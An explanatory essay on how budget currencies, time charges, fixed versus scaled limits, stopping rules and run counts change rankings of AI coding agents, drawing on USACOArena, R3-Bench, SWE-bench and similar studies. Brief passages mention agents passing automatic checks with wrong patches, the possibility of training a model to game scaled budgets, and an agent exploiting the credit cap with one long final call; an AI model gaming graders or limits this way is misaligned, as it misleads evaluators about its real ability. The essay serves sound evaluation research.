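A penalty also works only on errors that the grader can detect. After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code patch the contest's software flaws. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 20 to be wrong. A contest that relied on those checks would have rewarded the agent for those 20, however high the penalty.

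Testers can separate the abilities if they record the agent's confidence in each submission before it sees the verdict. Accuracy on problems that every agent has to answer measures skill. Comparing confidence with accuracy measures calibration, and comparing the agent's decisions with those of the threshold rule shows how well it acts on what it believes. A tester can also use these records to calculate the score for any penalty, as long as an outside rule decides what to submit. To learn what the agent itself would submit under a different penalty, the tester has to state that penalty and run the agent again.

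## Do rankings hold when the currency, the limit or the stopping rule changes?

In USACOArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-5-Codex second under every altered limit, price and scoring rule that Zhou and colleagues tried, but the places below them often changed. The experiments did not vary how to price tokens, whether to charge for time, whether to give every model the same limit, or what to do with unfinished work. Any of these choices can change the ranking even if the agents' abilities stay the same.

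### A currency tied to prices

Zhou and colleagues based the credit cost of each model's tokens on a public price list from September 2025. If a credit is worth about a millionth of a dollar, as estimated earlier, the limit of 20 million credits is worth $20. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 in each call:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one call | Calls within the limit |
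|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.27 / $1.10 | 1.1 cents | about 1,830 |
| GLM-4.5 | $0.59 / $2.19 | 2.3 cents | about 880 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.70 / $2.80 | 2.8 cents | about 710 |
| Kimi K2 | $1.00 / $2.75 | 3.4 cents | about 590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-Codex | $1.25 / $10.00 | 7.5 cents | about 270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3.00 / $15.00 | 13.5 cents | about 150 |

With the same credits, DeepSeek-V3 gets about 12 times as many calls as Claude Sonnet 4. The ratios also depend on the agent's mix of input and output tokens. Kimi K2 costs slightly less than Qwen3-235B for output tokens but more for input tokens, so either could get more calls.

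The extra calls made little difference in the main contest, because the cheapest models left nearly all their credits unspent. Prices mattered in the ties. These are the four models with the lowest average scores:

| Model | Average score | Average rank (of 8) | Credits spent on tokens | The same tokens at DeepSeek's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.72 | 6.00 | 1,320,000 | 360,000–530,000 |
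| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.39 | 6.95 | 1,280,000 | 94,000–115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 | 5.70 | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.06 | 6.00 | 230,000 | 230,000 |

The last column is calculated from the price list, and its ranges depend on how much of the text was input. Claude scored more than either DeepSeek model but had the worst average rank of all eight models. Most runs by these three models ended without a point, and ties went to the model that had used fewer credits. Claude seems to have used fewer tokens than either DeepSeek model, so it would probably have won many of these ties if the contest had charged every model the same price per token.

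Claude's failure to qualify in January explains only part of its low rank. Even if it came last in all five January runs, its average rank in the other 15 would still have been 6.6.

A price change could also reverse the order of the top two. Hints and tests use almost none of the budget, so doubling a model's token prices would have nearly the same effect as halving its credit limit. With half the limit, Gemini scored 8.3 in the February contest instead of 13.2. If Google had charged twice as much, Gemini might have finished behind GPT-5-Codex, which scored 12.0 under the standard rules. A score of 8.3 would still have been higher than the roughly 4 points that GPT-5-Codex scored in most of the later runs.

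Newer models can make the problem worse. At the Claude Fable 5.2 list prices given in the first section, the call in the example would cost 36 cents, compared with 13.5 cents for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. The $20 limit would cover 55 such calls. Organisers who rerun the contest with current models would have to raise the limit or accept that some of the strongest entrants get the fewest attempts. If they also update the prices of older models, a model that hasn't changed could get a different score.

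Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the reader is buying a model or studying one. Kapoor and colleagues made the same argument about dollar costs. Zhou and colleagues use the same ranking for both purposes.

### What a second costs

USACOArena charges an agent α credits for each second between the start and end of its run. With α at 1,000, an hour uses 3.6 million credits, or 18% of the limit. At a millionth of a dollar per credit, that is only $3.60. An organiser who valued an hour of waiting at $60 would have to set α at about 16,700, and elapsed time alone would then use up the whole limit in 20 minutes.

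Zhou and colleagues describe the charge for time as their key addition, but set α to zero in the main contest so that slow networks wouldn't count against a model. They studied time in a separate trial with teams of Codex agents, which all came from one provider. Each team had a different strategy:

| Team | Strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy Spendthrift | As many agents in parallel as possible, whatever the token cost | 3 |
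| Frugal Perfectionist | One step at a time, with as few tokens as possible | 8 |
| Cost-Aware Strategist | A mix of the two that depends on the remaining budget | 8 |

The fast team used much of its budget on messages between its agents. The frugal team took 300 minutes, and the mixed team reached the same score in much less time.

Zhou and colleagues treat the mixed team as the winner. But both teams have 8 points, so the contest's rules would rank them by credits, and the result would depend on α, the price of time in credits per second. Suppose the frugal team used 8 million credits on tokens in 300 minutes and the mixed team used 14 million in 100 minutes. The mixed team spent 6 million more on tokens but saved 12,000 seconds, so their totals are equal when α is 500. The frugal team wins if α is lower and the mixed team wins if it is higher, as long as both stay within the limit.

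The trial is weak evidence about teams in general. It gives one score per team with no measure of spread, and single runs of GPT-5-Codex in the main contest scored from 3 to 29. The researchers also assigned the strategies, so the scores don't show which one a group of agents would choose.

A team's advantage can also vary greatly between tasks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate work to others, with both building whole software repositories. In three extended runs, the team finished 16.2 points ahead on one task, 0.6 points ahead on another and 20.4 points behind on the third. In a contest with only one of these tasks, the choice of task could therefore have determined which arrangement ranked first.

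### The same limit or the same pressure

An organiser can give every model the same number of tokens or scale the number to how many each model normally uses. R3-Bench scales it, setting budgets at 20% or 80% of what each model uses without a limit. Wang and colleagues argue that a single limit would constrain models that naturally write at length more tightly, so scores would reflect how much a model writes as well as how well it allocates its budget.

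Scaling the budgets produces very unequal amounts. These are the limits for six mathematics problems without tools, with the average number solved:

| Model | Tokens at 20% | Solved | Tokens at 80% | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 472 | 3.78 | 1,888 | 4.18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8,317 | 3.54 | 33,265 | 4.32 |
| Hy-3 | 6,141 | 2.40 | 24,565 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19,161 | 2.34 | 76,642 | 3.94 |
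| GLM-5.2 | 1,412 | 2.32 | 5,647 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 0.72 | 913 | 2.52 |

At 20%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 84 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. An equal split would have given GPT-5.5 only 38 tokens per problem, about the length of one sentence, and the researchers estimate that it would have scored close to zero.

GPT-5.5 came last by a wide margin at 20%. But it solved more problems with 913 tokens than GLM-5.2 did with 1,412, Hy-3 with 6,141 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 19,161. If every model had been limited to about 900 tokens, GPT-5.5 would probably have come second or third, although models that usually write at length might write more briefly if told of the limit. Its last place is very weak evidence of how it would compare with the others under the same token limit.

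These habits also depend partly on settings. Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning modes of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the providers don't reveal the reasoning text, while the other four models reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 would have used far more tokens when it had no limit, so its 20% budget would also have been far larger.

A scaled budget can reward waste, while a fixed limit does not. A model that needlessly checks every answer twice uses more tokens in the unlimited runs, so it gets a larger allowance in the contest. There it could drop the extra checks and spend the tokens on other problems. A developer who knew the rule could train a model to do this.

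Fixed limits also introduce bias, since the same limit may stop one agent early and leave another unaffected. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that check whether other code meets a written specification. When the limit rose from 30 to 50 steps, two open-weight agents went from submitting a program on 68% and 77% of tasks to submitting one on 95%, while GPT-5.6-sol's results hardly changed. The open-weight agents did worse at 30 steps partly because they hadn't finished, a disadvantage that mostly disappeared at 50 steps.

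Scaled budgets are better for testing whether a model uses its own ability well, but they are misleading for comparing what different models can do with the same resources. Scores from R3-Bench shouldn't be read as a ranking of models.

### Many short attempts or one long one

A ranking of agents is a ranking of models in particular harnesses, and the best harness may depend on the budget. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared three ways of spending the same budget with the same models. They used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, all published after the models' release. The limit was $2 per problem in one comparison and 50 calls per problem in another.

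In the simplest method, the model wrote a complete solution on each call, with no memory of earlier attempts. The second method spent the whole budget on one run of SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model write, run and debug code at a command line. The third split the budget among three separate SWE-agent runs. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the site's tests.

At every budget up to the limit, repeated sampling solved more problems than either use of SWE-agent, for every model and all three levels of the site's contests. The agents did worst with small budgets, and more money only slightly narrowed the gap. They also solved fewer problems per call, so the higher price of their longer prompts can't fully explain the result. SWE-agent's costs already included the discount for text it had sent before.

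A language model that reviewed the agents' failures attributed 19.3% to an inefficient algorithm, 7.4% to repeated small changes to a wrong approach, and 7.0% to poor debugging. Running tests does little to fix an inefficient algorithm, the most common of these causes. That usually takes a new idea, which may be more likely to come from a fresh attempt than from another round of repairs.

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C dollars pays for C/c independent attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

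(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−C × s), where s = −ln(1 − p) / c

The best method is therefore the one with the highest s, at least when the budget is large enough to pay for many attempts. Suppose a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent run costs 50 cents and succeeds 50% of the time. The call has an s of 2.1, and the agent run has an s of 1.4. A $2 budget pays for 40 calls, which give a 98.5% chance of at least one success, or four agent runs, which give a 93.8% chance. To match the calls, the agent would have to succeed on about 65% of its runs.

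The rule applies to one problem with a known chance of success, so applying it to an average over many problems can give the wrong answer. Suppose the calls succeed 20% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, for an average of 10%. Forty calls per problem then solve nearly all of the first half, or about 50% overall. An agent with a 50% chance per call on every problem would still solve 93.8%.

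Free verdicts also help repeated sampling. At a 10% success rate, it submits an average of nine rejected programs before one is accepted, while an agent run apparently submits one program at the end. Nine rejections would add three hours to a team's total time under the ICPC's rules. In USACOArena, they would add only 900 credits, which count only in a tie. In a software project with no automatic judge, someone would have to find the one good program among the ten.

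The finding is similar to that of Kapoor and colleagues, who found that plain retrying matched elaborate agents on short programming problems. It may not extend to work on large repositories, where an agent has to search through files before it can write anything useful.

A more elaborate harness can still win a contest that ranks agents by points first. On the US Open problems, Zhou and colleagues matched GPT-5-Codex against Codex-CLI, which adds an agent framework to the same model. Codex-CLI won every match, averaging 9.5 points to 5, but it used 15 million credits, compared with GPT-5-Codex's 4 million. A deduction of more than about 0.4 points per million credits would have reversed the order.

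Harnesses also affect rankings in ordinary benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and found that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 29.8 points, more than the difference between the first and thirtieth entries. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found smaller effects for strong models. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, while Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5. Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.3 in two harnesses and behind it in the third, although by only about four tasks out of 642.

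### What counts when the budget runs out

When an agent reaches its limit, the organisers have to decide whether to grade its unfinished work. Suppose two agents face 100 tasks with a limit of 30 steps each. The first submits 50 correct programs and leaves no other correct ones in its files. The second submits 45 and leaves another 10 correct programs that it was still checking when it reached the limit. The first agent wins by 50 to 45 if only submissions count, but the second wins by 55 to 50 if the organisers also grade the programs left in the files.

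Benchmarks differ widely in their limits and stopping rules. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives each task 50 minutes and grades the code as it stands at the deadline. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the original SWE-bench Pro has a version with a limit of 50 calls and $2, and its harness automatically submits the agent's changes when either runs out. The agent never learns that there is a limit. Under this rule, an agent that edits files early has an advantage over one that reads widely first, even if both would eventually find the same repair.

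*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is much harsher. Its agents handle 20 successive requests to change the same software, with a total of two hours for running commands. If an agent uses up that time, its whole run scores zero, including earlier requests it handled correctly. The agent isn't told the time limit or the number of requests, so it can't pace itself. A slow but accurate agent could finish below a fast one that made more mistakes but fixed them before the end.

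Telling agents about the limit can change how much work they submit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents up to 120 commands and required them to submit their work explicitly. Each message included a count of the commands used, because without it agents tended to explore until the budget was gone and submit nothing. Without the count, a ranking would have depended heavily on which agents happened to submit before their commands ran out.

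More time can also make the result worse. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found five cases in which a coding agent produced the exact reference repair and later destroyed it. Saving a copy after each edit recovered all five. In one run in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, the software passed 747 tests after two and a half hours, but the final version didn't build, so it scored zero. Scoring the best version so far instead of the last one changed few other results in that study.

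An agent's own tests are an unreliable signal for a harness that tries to stop each agent as soon as its work looks finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested eight open models and found that the final code failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs where the agent had passed one of its own tests.

USACOArena avoids the problem of late damage, because an agent keeps its points for an accepted program whatever it does afterwards. It gives no points for a program written but not submitted. An agent is likely to have at most a few such programs when it hits its limit, but a single Platinum problem is worth 10 points, and Gemini averaged only 14 per contest.

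The limit isn't exact either. Gemini exceeded the apparent cap of 10 million credits by 12,000 to 307,000 in its separate runs on problems it never solved, presumably because the harness let it finish the call it had started. An agent near its limit could exploit this by making one very long final call.

The fairest simple rule is probably to tell agents the limit, warn them when they are close to it, and grade the last complete version they saved. Organisers can also publish scores with and without unfinished work. If the order changes, the ranking depends partly on when agents submit.

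### Identical agents, different scores

Even when the rules stay the same, the same agent can get very different results. Zhou and colleagues ran nine matches between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and few ended in a tie. There was also no simple relation between the credits a copy used and the points it earned.

Copies that failed on their first problem tended to do badly, which the researchers put down partly to excessive caution afterwards. The lost credits alone might explain it, because an agent that fails on its first problem has fewer credits for the other 11 and would tend to score less even if it played exactly as before. Researchers could separate the two effects by assigning the first problem at random and, in half of the runs, restoring the credits spent on it.

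The variation sets a minimum on how many runs a ranking needs. If two agents' scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their true averages differ by d points, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 7.8 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

runs. In the main experiment, Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 and GPT-5-Codex's 7.6. Applying the formula to four pairs of models, and taking the differences in their published averages as the true ones, gives:

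| Pair | Difference in average score | Runs needed by each |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 | 11.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Codex | 4.6 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | about 50 |
| GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B | 0.7 | about 90 |

These estimates are rough because the standard deviations include differences between the four contests as well as luck, and the formula is less reliable for very small numbers of runs. They still show that a few runs are enough to separate Gemini from the weaker models, but the order of the weaker models is mostly guesswork. With three runs per version, as in the experiments with altered rules, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5-Codex would have to be about 14 points to be detected reliably.

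Zhou and colleagues planned 20 runs per model, five in each contest. Their reported averages can't come from 20 whole-number scores, but all eight fit 18, so two runs seem to be missing. Assuming 18 runs, Gemini's 4.6-point lead has a 95% range from roughly half a point to almost nine. Gemini finished ahead in 14 of 20 runs, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Gemini was probably the better contestant under these rules, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase "invariably secure the first and second ranks" suggests.

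The ranking also depends on how results are averaged. Zhou and colleagues order the models by average rank, which puts Qwen3-235B (4.00) above GLM-4.5 (4.35). GLM-4.5 has the higher average score, 2.3 points to 1.6, because it had some much better runs. Average rank doesn't reflect the size of a win, so it favours the steadier model.

Repeating the same contests also can't make up for having only four, especially when one, the US Open, supplied more than half of Gemini's lead. Another hundred runs would measure performance on the same 48 problems precisely, but the ranking could still change with the next season's set. New contests are more valuable than extra runs once chance has a reasonably small effect on the results within each contest.

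Each run provides more information when a benchmark's tasks are separate than when they share a budget. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts per task over 322 tasks, so a lucky start on one doesn't affect the others. In a contest with a shared budget, one early mistake can lower the score on all the remaining problems. Three runs of a 12-problem contest therefore provide much less evidence than 36 separate attempts.

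The best agents are hard to tell apart even on larger benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that the top entries on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could separate them. The study could sort the entries into only two or three groups. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which compared agents on 48 shared tasks, notes that wrong test verdicts make a ranking even less certain, and that failing to find a significant difference between two agents doesn't show they are equally good. A contest could likewise publish groups of agents and order them only where the runs support it.

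### Whether the opponents matter

USACOArena shows every agent the current rankings, which may change how agents compete. An agent that is far behind might gamble, while one that is well ahead might save credits for the tiebreak. Adding or removing a strong rival could then change the other agents' scores and perhaps their order.

GPT-5-Codex's scores on the US Open problems are suggestive:

| Opponents | Average score | Credits used |
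|---|---|---|
| The seven other models in the main contest | 3.0 | not given |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 8 million |
| Codex-CLI | 5 | 4 million |

GPT-5-Codex faced the same 12 problems each time. All five of its runs in the main contest scored 3, but at least one of its runs against GPT-5 must have scored 8 or more. GPT-5 won those matches easily, so GPT-5-Codex may have responded to losing by taking more risks.

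Chance is also a reasonable explanation. If GPT-5-Codex had a one-in-four chance of scoring above 3 in any run, it would fail to do so in five straight runs 24% of the time and succeed at least once in three runs 58% of the time. The harness or the model version could also have changed between the experiments. The first explanation doesn't fit GPT-5-Codex's matches against Codex-CLI very well, since it was losing those too but used only half as many credits.

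In a simple controlled test, the researchers could run one agent alone on the same problems and vary only the rankings it sees. It would see an invented rival at 20 points in some runs, a rival at zero in others, and no rankings in the rest. If the agent's choice of problems and average score stayed the same, organisers could compare results from contests with different entrants. If they changed, each score would apply only to the set of entrants the agent faced, and a new model would need new matches against the others to join the ranking.
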